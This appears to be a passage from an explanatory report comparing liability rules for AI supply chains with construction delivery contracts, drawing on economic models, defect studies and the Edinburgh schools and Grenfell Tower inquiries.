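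This result depends on the court judging precautions accurately. Suppose it is so hard to find out how the developer trained its model that the court notices a missing precaution only one time in four. The developer's expected damages fall from €25,000 to €6,250, which is less than the €8,000 precaution, so it skips the precaution and the total rises to €33,000. Courts can also ask for too much. Suppose the court wrongly required the tool provider to take a €7,000 measure that worked no better than the €3,000 one. If the tool provider took only the cheaper measure, it would be liable for the remaining 0.5% chance of an accident, which would bring its expected cost to €8,000. It would therefore take the €7,000 measure, and the total would be €25,000.

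A court has less to decide under strict liability, where it needs to establish only that the agent caused the harm and how large the harm was. Under a fault rule, it must judge the care taken by every firm in the chain, including choices by the developer that the integrator could not see. The court does have some advantages over the integrator, since it examines one accident instead of every possible one and may be able to order the developer to open its files.

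| Rule | Who takes precautions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator alone liable, no upstream contracts | Integrator | €35,000 |
| Equal shares | Integrator | €35,000 |
| Developer 60%, integrator 40% | Developer and integrator | €23,000 |
| Integrator alone liable, buys and verifies upstream care | All three | €21,000 |
| Integrator alone liable, with assets of €200,000 | Nobody | €50,000 |
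| Fault rule, accurate court | All three | €21,000 |
| Fault rule, court usually misses the developer's fault | Integrator and tool provider | €33,000 |

### Models of liability for AI errors

Economists have begun to apply this theory to AI. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study a developer and an expert, such as a doctor or an architect, who uses the developer's AI. The expert chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may injure somebody else. The AI recommends one, but when it hallucinates, its answer is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to double-check the answer, which catches some hallucinations but not all. The developer can invest in making the AI more reliable, but the expert sees only the AI's price, not this investment.

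If the expert is liable, she checks as often as she should, given how reliable the AI is. But the developer invests nothing in improving the product, because buyers cannot see the improvement and so would not pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it does invest, though less than it ideally should, and the expert may become careless because somebody else will pay. An expert who worries about her reputation may instead check too much, or avoid the AI altogether because she knows she would not bother to check it.

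Making the expert liable can be the better rule only if it leads her to double-check and the checking is worthwhile. With the values in De Chiara and colleagues' illustration, it is better to make the expert liable when the AI is free of hallucination between about 14% and 65% of the time. Above 65%, the developer should be liable. The best rule could therefore change as AI improves. For activities that are worth doing even without the AI's advice, making the developer liable is always better.

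De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer pay only if the expert has double-checked. This rule encourages the expert to check, sometimes too much, and requires her to prove in court that she did. Splitting the damages is a compromise, since when the expert bears a larger share, she checks better but the developer invests less.

The conflict disappears under the alternative assumption that everyone can see how reliable the AI is. Making the expert alone liable then gives the best result, because the developer can charge for every improvement. The expert is closer to the clinic in the prescription case than to the integrator, but whether an integrator can pay its suppliers to take more care depends on the same condition.

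The model has one developer, no integrator, and no contracts under which payments depend on whether an accident happens. It also assumes that both parties can pay. De Chiara and colleagues cite work by Hay and Spier, who found that when users cannot pay in full, it may help to make the manufacturer liable for the shortfall. If the developer had to cover the €800,000 that the start-up could not pay, its own precaution would cost it €8,000 and reduce its expected liability by €16,000. It would take the precaution, and the total would fall from €50,000 to €38,000. If the developer could also verify the other two firms' precautions, it would pay for those as well, and the total would be €21,000.

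Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, is more optimistic about developers that are not liable. In this model, one developer supplies several competing firms, and only those firms bear the cost of accidents. The developer still invests in safety, because a safer AI model saves the firms money and lets the developer charge them more. This result differs from De Chiara and colleagues' largely because Tsoy's firms know how much the developer has invested when they negotiate the price.

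Even so, the developer may invest too little, because it gets only part of the benefit. In the three-firm example, it would act if it could receive at least 40% of the €20,000 that its precaution saves the integrator. It has more reason to act when the same improvement serves many customers. With two such integrators, it would need only 20% from each. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic accidents and treats the competing firms as alike.

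*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer and the specialists who adapt its technology, and finds that weak safety requirements for the specialists alone can make the final product less safe than no requirements would. In an illustration with three specialists, this happened to the products of two. The developer might, for example, do less to make its technology safe if it knew that its customers had to meet a minimum anyway.

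In Tsoy's model, by contrast, minimum standards never reduce safety, whether they apply to the developer or to its customers, although very strict ones can drive firms out of the market. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the other model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining. Both papers are theoretical, and neither tests its prediction on actual firms.

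## Whether single or shared contracts produce fewer defects

Economists have used models to predict how firms will behave under each liability rule, but nobody has yet compared the accidents that AI agents cause under different rules. Building researchers, however, have compared finished buildings by contract type for about 30 years. If a firm that answers for everything has more reason to prevent faults, design-build projects should have fewer of them than design-bid-build projects, where the designer and the builder can blame each other.

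Most of this research concerns cost and speed, because data on prices and dates are easier to collect than data on faults. A building can be finished early and on budget and still have a leaking roof, so figures on cost and speed can't show which type of contract produces fewer defects.

Researchers have counted defects that appear at different stages. Rework is work redone during construction because it was wrong the first time. At handover, the owner's side lists anything unfinished or unsatisfactory, such as a cracked tile or a missing handrail, on what Americans call a punch list. In the first year, the builder usually repairs faults under a warranty. Latent defects may appear only after that. The prescription agent's fault was also latent, because the clinic noticed nothing wrong until a patient fell.

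### Cost and speed in 1998 and 2018

Sanvido and Konchar's *Project Delivery Systems* (1998) persuaded many American owners to try design-build. Working for the Construction Industry Institute, a research consortium, they collected data on 351 buildings finished between 1984 and 1998. They compared design-build, design-bid-build and construction management at risk using regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Molenaar and Franz repeated the study in 2018 with 212 newer buildings, including 81 design-build, 53 design-bid-build and 78 construction management at risk.

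The table shows how design-build compared with design-bid-build in each study. Cost growth is the percentage by which the final cost exceeded the original contract price, and schedule growth is the percentage by which the actual duration exceeded the original schedule. Delivery speed is the number of square feet completed per month, counted from the start of design.

| Measure | 1998 study | 2018 study | Variation the 2018 model explains |
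|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per square foot | 6% lower | 0.3% lower | 99% |
| Cost growth | 5.2 points lower | 3.8 points lower | 22% |
| Schedule growth | 11.4 points lower | 1.7 points lower | 21% |
| Construction speed | 12% faster | 36% faster | 88% |
| Delivery speed | 33% faster | 102% faster | 89% |

Design-build's speed advantage is large and has grown. An office building that took 40 months from first sketch to completion under design-bid-build would take about 20 under design-build, mainly because a design-builder can start digging foundations while its architects are still drawing the upper floors.

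The cost advantage is much less certain. The 2018 model explains only about 22% of the variation in cost growth, or 12.5% after the usual correction for the number of factors in the model. The estimated effect of design-build on cost growth is not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly account for it. Before any adjustment, average cost growth was 3.2% for design-bid-build and 2.8% for design-build, while individual projects typically varied by seven to nine points around those averages. On a $20 million school, the adjusted gap of 3.8 points would save the owner $760,000, but the unadjusted gap would save about $84,000.

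The model for cost per square foot explains far more of the variation (99%), but one of its inputs is the original contract price, which by itself predicts the final cost fairly well.

A newer study, Ibrahim and Hanna's *Comparative Analysis of Project Performance Between Different Project Delivery Systems* (2019), also found that costs grew most under design-bid-build. It analysed 109 projects, mostly American, with an average cost of about $150 million. The other three models, design-build, construction management at risk and integrated project delivery, did not differ significantly from one another. Lower cost growth therefore did not depend on having one responsible firm, because construction management at risk, which keeps two separate contracts, did as well as design-build.

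### The dispute over overruns

In *Project Delivery Systems and Project Change*, Ibbs, Kwak and colleagues (2003) analysed 67 projects from several countries in the Construction Industry Institute's database. They found that design-build clearly saved time, but its effects on cost and productivity were not convincing. They suggested that the contractor's experience and skill in managing projects might matter more than the delivery model.

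*Time and Cost Performance of Design–Build Projects* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2016) used a much larger sample and caused an argument. It examined 418 American projects from a database kept by a trade body, the Design-Build Institute of America (DBIA). More than three-quarters finished on time or early, but 54.9% cost more than the contract price, and the average overrun was 6.9%. The database covers only design-build, so Chen and colleagues had to rely on earlier studies to compare these results with other methods.

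DBIA objected that its database records each project's first and last price but not the reason for the difference. If an owner decides halfway through to add a gymnasium, the project appears to have overrun. ENR's *Disputed Design-Build Study Raises Questions About Costs* reports that one of the researchers agreed with this criticism.

The objection is fair, but it also applies to figures that favour design-build. Molenaar and Franz also calculated cost growth from the original contract price and the final cost, and they describe no correction for work that owners added later. If owners add more work under one delivery model than another, the difference in cost growth would partly reflect that added work rather than poorer cost control.

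How the owner pays may matter as much as the number of contracts. In Chen and colleagues' sample, design-build projects with a guaranteed maximum price ran over by an average of 3%. Projects where the owner reimbursed the builder's costs and added a fee ran over by 20%, though there were only 19 of these. Molenaar and Franz also found significantly less cost growth on design-build projects with a guaranteed maximum price.

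*Performance Comparison of Alternative Delivery Methods in Water and Wastewater Projects* (2026), a University of Nevada, Las Vegas, study, compared 338 projects. Among those with complete records, average cost growth was 3.9% for design-bid-build, 1.8% for design-build and 1.7% for construction management at risk. None of the differences was statistically significant. Among projects costing between $10 million and $110 million, design-build had the least schedule growth.

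The average design-build project in that sample cost $107 million, about eight times as much as the average design-bid-build project, so the researchers repeated the comparison for projects of similar size. They also calculated that their tests had a low to moderate chance of detecting differences in cost growth as small as the ones they saw, which means the tests could have missed a modest saving.

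Most owners in a Dodge Data & Analytics survey reported strong performance on budget and schedule whichever model they had used, according to ENR's *Which Project Delivery System Yields the Best Results*. The architects and contractors surveyed disagreed widely about the benefits of each model.

### Defects under one contract

The 1998 study used seven measures of quality, according to the Construction Industry Institute's *Project Delivery Systems* (1997), a summary of the findings. All three delivery models met or exceeded customers' expectations on average, and the differences between them were "subtle". Design-build scored slightly higher overall and design-bid-build slightly lower.

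These scores depend on the owner's expectations. *A Comparison of Project Delivery Systems on United States Federal Construction Projects* (Moore, 1998), which reused data on 273 of the buildings, defines quality as how well a building performs compared with its owner's or user's expectations. An owner who expected little might therefore be pleased with a poor building. Molenaar and Franz did not measure quality in 2018, so the best-known evidence for design-build in the past decade contains nothing about defects.

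Rework is a more direct measure, and the main result is that it doesn't differ between delivery models. Love (2002), in *Influence of Project Type and Procurement Method on Rework Costs*, collected rework costs from 161 Australian projects by questionnaire. "Procurement method" is the usual Australian term for delivery model. The cost of rework did not depend on the procurement method or the type of building, though Love had expected it to depend on both. Rework accounted for 52% of the growth in project costs.

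This is a problem for the argument that one responsible firm will prevent mistakes. A design-builder pays for an architect's error and for any wall that workers have to knock down because of it, so it should have a strong reason to catch the error in the drawings. If that incentive worked well, rework should have cost less.

This incentive should reduce design errors more than any other kind of fault. *Design Error Costs in Construction Projects* (2012) surveyed practitioners about the cost of design errors on 139 projects. Their estimates averaged 6.85% of the contract value in direct costs and 7.36% in indirect costs, or about $2.8 million in total on a $20 million school. Again, the cost did not vary significantly with the procurement method.

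The figures are estimates, and the researchers describe them as evidence of what practitioners perceive. If practitioners apply one rule of thumb about the cost of design errors to every job, their answers will look alike even when the real costs differ. Love's questionnaire may have the same weakness where firms had not tracked their rework. The two studies are some evidence against a large advantage for design-build, but they can't rule out a moderate one.

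Other studies have had different results. The Nevada team's review of earlier research includes work by Thomas, who found significantly less rework under design-build than under design-bid-build. It also covers two studies of water projects. Shane compared 31 design-build projects with 69 design-bid-build projects and found no significant difference in quality. Feghaly found that design-build did better than both other models on warranty problems and latent defects.

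Feghaly's result matters because few researchers have looked for latent defects. But it concerns water and wastewater plants, where much of the cost goes on pumps and treatment equipment. A firm that designs and installs such a system can test it before handover by running water through it, whereas a roof or a hidden wall tie is harder to test.

*Procuring for quality* (Curtis, Simpson and Kennerley, 2021), a New Zealand report for the building research organisation BRANZ, is less favourable to design-build. The literature it reviews suggests that traditional methods, along with management-oriented and some partnering ones, give clients the best chance of getting the quality they want. Its own evidence consists of interviews with people in the industry and opinion scores, not counts of defects. It advises clients who can't specify or check quality themselves to hire somebody independent to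 do it. A design-bid-build owner normally gets this checking from its designer, but a design-build owner has to arrange it separately.

### Defects under a shared contract

The evidence on shared contracts is thinner, but it includes direct counts of defects. El Asmar and Hanna compared projects that used integrated project delivery, the pooled-profit model, with projects that used the other three models. They studied 35 projects, none more than five years old.

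Their tests produce p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the type of contract had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Integrated project delivery | Other models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiencies during construction, per $1 million (median) | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.001 |
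| Punch-list items, per $1 million (median) | 8.98 | 32.39 | 0.013 |
| Cost of punch-list work | Lower | Higher | 0.003 |
| Rated quality of building systems | Higher | Lower | 0.032 |
| Warranty costs in the first year | Lower | Higher | 0.040 |
| Cost of latent defects after the first year | No clear difference | No clear difference | 0.442 |

On a $100 million hospital wing, these medians would mean about 20 deficiencies (problems such as failed inspections) during construction instead of 140, and about 900 punch-list items instead of 3,200. The owners did not clearly pay more for the improvement, since neither cost per square foot nor cost growth differed significantly.

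The estimates are imprecise because the sample is small. The true difference in punch-list items could plausibly be as low as 3 or as high as 48 per million dollars. All the p-values in the table also come from one-sided tests, which check only for an advantage for integrated project delivery and give p-values about half as large as tests that check for a difference in either direction. Running six tests also raises the chance of finding at least one significant result by luck. After doubling the p-values and dividing the 0.05 threshold by six, a common precaution, only the findings of fewer deficiencies during construction and less money spent on punch-list work remain significant.

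The result for latent defects is the least informative of the six. El Asmar and Hanna counted only costs that arose after the first year, and some of their buildings were probably too new to have had many such costs. Serious structural faults can take much longer than five years to appear, so the 35 projects can't show whether shared contracts prevent them.

An earlier study by Cho and Ballard (2011), which El Asmar and Hanna describe, compared 49 projects with and without integrated project delivery and found no significant difference in savings of time or money. It measured nothing else, so it does not contradict the findings on defects, and the two studies agree on cost. Cho and Ballard did find that projects improved when teams used the Last Planner System, a method of planning production that an owner could adopt under any contract.

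Later work found some of the same gains. Hanna (2016) surveyed contractors and construction managers for *Benchmark Performance Metrics for Integrated Project Delivery* and found that integrated and near-integrated projects did better on communication, change management and business results, but did not list quality among the gains. Approving a change to the work took an average of 1.9 weeks on these projects instead of 4.8.

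Ibrahim and Hanna could compare integrated project delivery and design-build directly because their 109 projects included roughly 18 under integrated project delivery and 25 under design-build. The table gives the p-value for each pair of delivery methods.

| Comparison | Punch-list items per $1 million | Rated quality of building systems |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated project delivery against design-bid-build | Fewer under integrated (0.014) | Higher under integrated (0.002) |
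| Design-build against design-bid-build | Fewer under design-build (0.041) | No clear difference (0.799) |
| Integrated project delivery against design-build | No clear difference (0.815) | Higher under integrated (0.013) |
| Construction management at risk against design-bid-build | No clear difference (0.447) | No clear difference (0.057) |

Ibrahim and Hanna's study is the best recent evidence that a single contract reduces defects, since design-build owners received shorter punch lists than design-bid-build owners. Owners with a shared contract did as well as design-build owners on that measure. Design-build did no better than design-bid-build on the rated quality of the building. The study did not test warranty costs or latent defects, so it doesn't show whether the shorter lists meant fewer problems years later. It used the same survey as El Asmar and Hanna, and the two samples may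 overlap, so it is probably not a fully independent confirmation of their findings.

### What a defect count includes

A punch list counts a scratched door and a fire door that does not close as one item each. *Attaining Zero Defects Within Building Schools for the Future* (Boothman, Higham and Horsfall, 2012) examines the records of nine secondary schools that one English local authority completed between 2006 and 2010. Many of the recorded defects were cosmetic, and some of the marks appeared when schools moved their own furniture and equipment into the new buildings.

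The same project team built all nine schools in three phases. Total recorded defects rose sharply in the second phase and fell in the third, but remained above the first-phase level. Recorded latent defects, however, fell to zero after the first phase. A researcher looking only at the total would have concluded that the team was getting worse. Boothman and colleagues question whether defect counts are a good measure of quality.

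The legal definition of a defect is part of the difficulty. A standard British design-and-build contract defines a defect as "materials or workmanship not in accordance with this agreement". By this definition, a sound concrete-block wall is defective if the owner ordered brick, and a poor design that the builder followed exactly might not count as a defect.

The defect count also depends on how carefully people look for defects and record them. Under design-bid-build, the architect who inspects the work has good reason to write everything down, because the list may matter in a later dispute. Under integrated project delivery, where such disputes are less likely, an electrician who sees a misplaced socket may just move it. The number of formal records could therefore fall by more than the number of defects. Hanna's figures fit this explanation. Integrated projects averaged 3.9 formal requests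 for information per million dollars, compared with 8 on other projects, possibly because the builder could ask the architect directly.

The quality ratings have a different problem, which is that they mostly measure how good a building the owner ordered. El Asmar and Hanna asked respondents to rate 11 building systems, such as the structure and the finishes, on a scale from "Economy" to "High Efficiency Premium". Marble floors would score well on this scale even if the builder laid them badly.

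Dividing defects by cost can mislead too. A hospital may contain a scanner worth several million dollars that adds only a few items to the punch list, while a school of the same price has many more rooms, doors and ceilings to inspect. Since integrated project delivery is most common for hospitals and laboratories, counting defects per million dollars may make it look better than it is. Ibrahim and Hanna checked for this, however, and found that their four groups had a similar mix of building types and that building type did not significantly affect performance.

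### Who chooses the contract and who reports the result

Owners choose delivery models for reasons that may also affect the number of defects. Suppose that a simple project has 10 defects per million dollars and a difficult one has 30, whatever the contract. If owners used design-build for 80 of 100 simple projects and 20 of 100 difficult ones, and design-bid-build for the rest, design-build projects would average 14 defects per million dollars and design-bid-build projects 26, although the contract had no effect.

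Molenaar and Franz adjusted for the size, type and complexity of a building, but it is harder to adjust for the owner. Most of El Asmar and Hanna's projects came from what they call "progressive private owners". An organisation willing to try a new kind of contract is likely to have experienced staff, a long-term interest in its buildings and enough money to reject the cheapest bidder. Such an owner might have had fewer defects under any contract. The law may require a public authority to accept the lowest bid, and Curtis and colleagues argue that competition on price alone harms quality.

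El Asmar and Hanna collected most of their data from the construction manager or general contractor, because that firm has most of the project records. But the punch list records faults in that firm's own work, and under integrated project delivery the firm had a stake in the experiment's success. Love and the researchers on design errors relied on questionnaires too. Questionnaires sent to volunteers tend to miss the worst projects, since a firm in a lawsuit over a project has little reason to describe that project to a researcher.

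Trade bodies are another source of selection bias. Of the 84 design-build projects in the 2026 water comparison, 54 came from DBIA's database. Project teams and owners submit the information in it, and they are more likely to submit projects they are proud of. DBIA's *New Research Shows Design-Build Continues to Deliver Project Most Efficiently* also publicised the 2018 results as proof that design-build projects are faster and more reliable on cost and schedule. The data support the claim about speed, but the 2018 estimates for cost and schedule growth were not statistically significant.

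DBIA's database may leave out failures, which would make design-build look better, but it also counts owners' additions as overruns, which would make design-build look worse. Researchers can't estimate how far these biases cancel out without knowing why each price changed.

Chen and colleagues had no information on quality, and they warn that design-build's advantages could come with a loss of quality. A design-builder that has promised a fixed price controls the drawings as well as the work, so it can save money by specifying a cheaper pipe. That saving would count as a success in any comparison of cost and speed, and the owner may not find out about the pipe for years.

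### The contract or the team

Ibbs and colleagues suspected that the contractor's experience matters more than the form of contract. Later researchers have explained the good results in a similar way, suggesting that projects do well when the designer and builder start working together early and trust each other, whatever type of contract they use.

Franz, Molenaar and two colleagues examined this directly in 2017, using 204 projects that later supplied most of the data for the 2018 study. They measured team integration, meaning how far the owner, designer and builder worked together on shared activities, and group cohesion, meaning how committed they were to the task and to one another. Both were important to success under every delivery model. They concluded that the model provides the potential for success, but the team largely determines whether the project reaches it.

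In the 2018 regressions, cost growth was also about three points lower on projects whose respondents described the team's chemistry as excellent. This effect was statistically significant, unlike that of design-build itself. For delays, the strongest factor was whether the designer and builder had helped set the project's goals. Schedule growth was about 23 points lower when everyone on the team had taken part than when nobody had, while design-build accounted for less than two points.

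Molenaar and Franz then interviewed people from nine of the best-performing projects and seven of the worst, judged by cost and speed. In seven of the nine best projects, the designer and builder had started working together before the design was far advanced, compared with two of the seven worst. People on seven of the best projects and one of the worst described an emphasis on cooperation. People on four of the worst projects said inexperience had led to poor planning and uneven workmanship. One of the best projects, a seven-storey apartment block, used design-bid-build. Its owner had used that method many times and had brought the team together before construction.

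These findings have weaknesses too. People described the team's chemistry after the project was over, when it is easy to remember a successful team as a happy one. A dispute over a large overrun may also ruin good relationships, so that the bad result causes the bad chemistry. Sixteen interviews can suggest explanations but can't measure how much each contributes.

The numbers on early involvement are also puzzling. Molenaar and Franz list hiring the builder early among the factors that reduce cost growth. But they define this factor as the percentage of the design that was complete when the owner hired the builder, and its coefficient is negative, which would mean that projects had less cost growth when the builder was hired later. Either the definition or the interpretation is presumably a mistake. The effect was not statistically significant.

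Some evidence on defects themselves also suggests that the team matters. Boothman and colleagues cite a study by Josephson and Hammarlund, who watched seven Swedish building projects for four to six months each. They linked the defects to the motivation of the whole project organisation, and could not trace them to any single party or stage of the work. One person interviewed by Curtis and colleagues had seen the best quality where the client, designers, planner and builder were united.

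The effects of team and contract are hard to separate because the contract determines when the parties can start working together. If an owner has to finish the drawings before asking for bids, the builder can't comment on them while they are still easy to change. Design-build and integrated project delivery bring the parties together earlier, so early involvement may be how these contracts work rather than a competing explanation for their results. El Asmar and Hanna had a few projects whose teams worked in an integrated way without signing a shared contract. Those projects would have helped separate the two effects, but El Asmar and Hanna only plotted them separately and published no statistical test of them.

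Construction management at risk also helps separate the effect of early builder involvement from that of a single contract, because it brings the builder in early but keeps two contracts. Carpenter and Bausman's *Project Delivery Method Performance for Public School Construction* compared it with design-bid-build, using construction documents from 137 public schools in the southeastern United States. According to the Nevada team's summary, schools built under construction management at risk scored significantly higher on every aspect of product quality but cost more on most measures. Their owners got better buildings without making one firm responsible for both design and construction.

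## Two failures under a single contractor: Edinburgh's schools and Grenfell Tower

Averages across many projects reveal little about what happens within a single project. Two British inquiries examined projects in which one company was responsible to the client for both design and construction. One concerned schools in Edinburgh and the other Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London. Both inquiries were set up after serious failures, so they can't show how often such failures occur, but they do explain how these two came about.

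### The wall at Oxgangs

On 29 January 2016, a storm blew down about nine tonnes of brickwork at Oxgangs Primary School in Edinburgh. Pupils had not yet arrived, and nobody was hurt. Engineers then found faults in other schools from the same building programme. By April the council had closed 17 schools, and more than 7,000 pupils needed places elsewhere.

The council had bought the schools through a public-private partnership. It signed one contract with the Edinburgh Schools Partnership, a company set up by private investors. The company would design, build and finance the schools, then maintain them for about 30 years, in return for regular payments. It passed the design and building work to Miller Construction, which brought in architects and bricklayers. For the council, this was design-build with a very long warranty. Because the company had to maintain the schools, it should have had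 a reason to make sure they were built well.

The wall that fell had two layers of masonry, called leaves, with a gap between them. Metal ties cross the gap and stop strong winds from pulling the outer leaf away. Each end of a tie should sit at least 50 millimetres deep in the mortar. A 200-millimetre tie across a 100-millimetre gap leaves exactly 50 millimetres for each leaf. If the bricklayer lets the gap widen to 130 millimetres and sets the tie 50 millimetres into the inner leaf, only 20 millimetres reach into the outer one.

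According to the Scottish Government's *Building standards compliance and enforcement review*, the principal cause of the collapse was incorrectly installed wall ties. Investigators also found problems with header ties, which secure the top of a wall to the building's frame. Scottish local authorities reported similar defects in a significant number of recently built schools, including some outside Edinburgh.

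### Nobody watching the bricklayers

The council commissioned an independent inquiry under the architect John Cole, which reported in February 2017. It blamed the bricklaying, the supervision of the bricklayers, and the quality checks by both the subcontractor and the main contractor. Bricklayers cover the ties as the wall goes up, and the finished wall looks the same whether or not the ties hold, so an inspector has to check them during the work.

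As usual under design-build, the architects in Edinburgh worked for the contractor and did not check its work for the client. A client can instead employ a clerk of works, an inspector based on the site. The council and the partnership jointly hired a certifier to confirm that each school was complete, but the certifier's job did not include inspecting the walls as they were built. The inquiry criticised the lack of independent scrutiny and thought it was a mistake to rely on the private partner's own interest in good buildings. It recommended that public clients arrange independent inspection whatever the delivery model.

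These findings are a problem for the economic case for a single responsible firm, which depends on that firm being able to see how carefully its suppliers work. The partnership could have paid someone to stand beside the Oxgangs wall and look at the ties. Perhaps the danger seemed too remote, since a badly tied wall can stand for years until a severe storm. By then, the people who managed the job may have left and the contractor may belong to someone else.

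Galliford Try bought Miller in 2014. The Herald's *Edinburgh school crisis* reports Galliford Try's view that the bricklayer would have known about the fault in the wall and should have reported it to the main contractor. But the main contractor was responsible for checking the bricklayer's work. The bricklayer who built the wall did not respond to the inquiry's requests for evidence, and several leading bricklayers were reluctant to discuss current practice. The inquiry also had trouble obtaining records from 2000 to 2005, the main building years.

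The single contract did help with the cost of the repairs. The partnership agreed to pay, so the council did not have to prove whose mistake it was before the schools could reopen.

### Who answered for the cladding

The fire at Grenfell Tower on 14 June 2017 killed 72 people. A refurbishment between 2012 and 2016 had covered the outside of the tower with insulation and panels made of thin aluminium sheets around a plastic core. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024), the decision to use these panels was primarily responsible for the rapid spread of the fire. Insulation boards made by Celotex and Kingspan also contributed.

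The borough council owned the tower, but a tenant management organisation (TMO) ran it and acted as the client. The TMO first hired its own consultants, including the architects Studio E and the fire engineers Exova. In 2014 it appointed Rydon as main contractor under a design-and-build contract (the British term for design-build). Studio E then worked for Rydon, which subcontracted the cladding to a specialist, Harley Facades.

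Rydon therefore answered to the TMO for the whole job, including the cladding, and Harley answered to Rydon for its part of the work. Studio E was responsible for designing the outside wall and choosing its materials, according to the trade magazine Building's report on the findings. The TMO wanted cheaper panels, but Studio E still had to work out whether the building would comply with the regulations with those panels.

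Exova remained a consultant to the TMO, while the firms whose designs needed its advice now worked for the contractor, Rydon. Some of the people involved were confused about Exova's position, and nobody ever properly clarified it. Exova never completed its fire safety strategy for the refurbished building. In its last draft, from November 2013, it wrote that the work would not make fire spread on the outside any worse. A later version was supposed to confirm this, but none followed.

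Exova's main consultant on the job, Terence Ashton, knew that combustible cladding should not go on tall buildings and that polyethylene, the plastic in the panels, burned easily. He did not imagine that anyone would use such panels on a high-rise. This is the split between knowledge and control that Fraser and Suzor warn about. The design-and-build contract put most of the control in one firm but left the fire specialist outside that firm.

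### What each party assumed

The inquiry found that everyone who helped choose the materials thought someone else was responsible for making sure the materials were safe. According to the architecture magazine Dezeen, Studio E argued that its role was to guide the building's appearance and that others were responsible for fire safety. Inside Housing's *What the Grenfell Tower Inquiry report said about the key players* lists similar failings at other firms.

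| Party | Its job | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TMO | Client, with a legal duty to make sure designers were competent | Paid too little attention to fire safety |
| Rydon | Main contractor, answering to the TMO for design and construction | Had a casual attitude to fire safety and did not coordinate the design properly |
| Studio E | Architect, responsible for the outside wall | Did not recognise that the panels were dangerous or warn the TMO |
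| Harley | Designed and installed the cladding for Rydon | Thought that others, and in the end building control, would make sure the design was safe |
| Exova | Fire engineer, working for the TMO | Never finished its strategy for the refurbished building |
| Building control | The council department that checked the plans and work against the regulations | Did not pick up the errors in the design or materials |

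The inquiry accused Studio E, Rydon and Harley of "a casual approach to contractual relations". The three firms either misunderstood their obligations or gave them little attention. Each had an enforceable contract, but the people doing the work did not use the contracts to decide who should check what.

They were also vague about the rules. Official guidance set out two ways to show that the wall of a tall building was safe. The designer could choose materials that met a series of limits, or a laboratory could run a large fire test on the complete wall system. Most witnesses on the design thought the project had taken the first route or did not know which it had taken. Under the first route, the insulation should have been of limited combustibility, and neither the Celotex nor the Kingspan board was.

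Inexperience made it harder for the firms to spot each other's mistakes. Neither of the two architects who led the project day to day had worked on putting new cladding on a high-rise block of flats. Ashton had no formal qualification in fire engineering. On the client's side, Claire Williams thought of herself as the TMO's project manager, but there was some confusion about who, if anyone, formally held that job.

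### Misleading test data

The manufacturers made it harder for a careful designer to choose safe products. Celotex had its insulation tested in 2014 on a rig that contained extra fire-resisting boards, then did not mention those boards in its marketing. Kingspan relied for years on a 2005 test of one wall system, although the result did not apply to other systems and the company had since changed the product. Arconic, which made the panels, had test results from 2004 showing that they performed very badly when folded into the box-like "cassettes" used at Grenfell, but did not give those results to the body that certified the product. The inquiry found that all three companies had misled the market.

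This is the best argument in the firms' defence, because a contractor can't easily repeat a manufacturer's fire tests. But some information about the danger was public. In 2011 the Centre for Windows and Cladding Technology, an industry body, advised that mineral wool was the only commonly used insulation of limited combustibility. Studio E's specification referred to an earlier standard from the same body, and that standard repeated the official limit on insulation in tall buildings. Harley and Studio E could have learned from these documents that the boards needed closer checking.

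The 2011 advice also warned that a large fire test applies to the complete wall, including the panels, the insulation and the barriers between them, and that changing any one of these can change the result. Nobody tested Grenfell's combination before the fire, and the prescription agent's parts had not been tested together either.

### How far the single contract was to blame

Both cases show that one firm can be liable for a whole building while the people working on it are confused about their duties. We cannot conclude that the single contract caused the confusion, because nobody can compare either project with the same project under separate contracts, and other explanations are at least as likely.

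At Grenfell, Studio E might well have made the same errors if it had kept working for the TMO. Its staff had little experience of this kind of work, and they had written the specification before Rydon took over. Building control should have caught the errors under any contract. Grenfell is also a poor example of pure design-build. The client began with separate consultants and transferred some of them to Rydon halfway through, but not the fire engineer, and the transfer caused part of the confusion.

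The case against the single contract is somewhat stronger in Edinburgh. The inquiry found that the way the council and its partner used the private finance model increased the risk of poor design and construction, though it did not blame private finance as such. Under the contract, the architect no longer worked for the client, and nobody arranged enough independent inspection to make up for this. The owner could have kept the single contract and fixed the problem by hiring a clerk of works.

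The two cases are strong evidence against one version of the argument for integration, that a firm which has to pay for failures will organise itself to prevent them. Rydon had good reason to avoid a disastrous fire, and the Edinburgh partnership faced 30 years of repairs, but both could still assume that someone further down the chain had checked. In the prescription case, a contract could make the integrator responsible for every wrong dose, and its engineers could still assume that the database company or the clinic's doctors were checking the figures.

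### Named dutyholders and approval points

Parliament's main response to Grenfell was the Building Safety Act 2022. The Act and the regulations under it make named people and firms, called dutyholders, responsible for particular jobs. In England, the client on a building project with more than one contractor must appoint a principal designer and a principal contractor. The principal designer plans and coordinates the design so that the building will comply with building regulations, and the principal contractor does the same for the construction work. Once people move into a high-rise, an accountable person, usually the owner or whoever has to repair the shared parts, must assess and manage the risks of fire and structural failure.

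Older regulations already required the TMO to name a safety coordinator for the refurbishment, and it appointed Artelia, which also managed the project's costs. The role covered health and safety during design and construction. Artelia's appointment ended in October 2015, before the refurbishment was finished, because new regulations had replaced the role. The newer dutyholders have a wider job because they must make sure that the building itself complies.

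The Act also sets approval points, known as gateways, for higher-risk buildings, which are mainly those at least 18 metres or seven storeys high with at least two homes. The first gateway is at the planning stage. The second requires the Building Safety Regulator to approve the detailed design before construction can begin, and the third requires it to check the finished building before anyone moves in. The client also needs approval for major changes during construction, so a late switch to cheaper cladding should no longer go ahead without a check from outside the project.

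Dutyholders must also keep a digital record, called the golden thread, of the design, the materials and later changes. They hand it to the accountable person when the building is finished. At Grenfell, such a record could have shown that the fire strategy was unfinished. In Edinburgh, where the inquiry struggled to find construction records, it might have helped investigators, but only if somebody had looked at the ties and written down what they saw.

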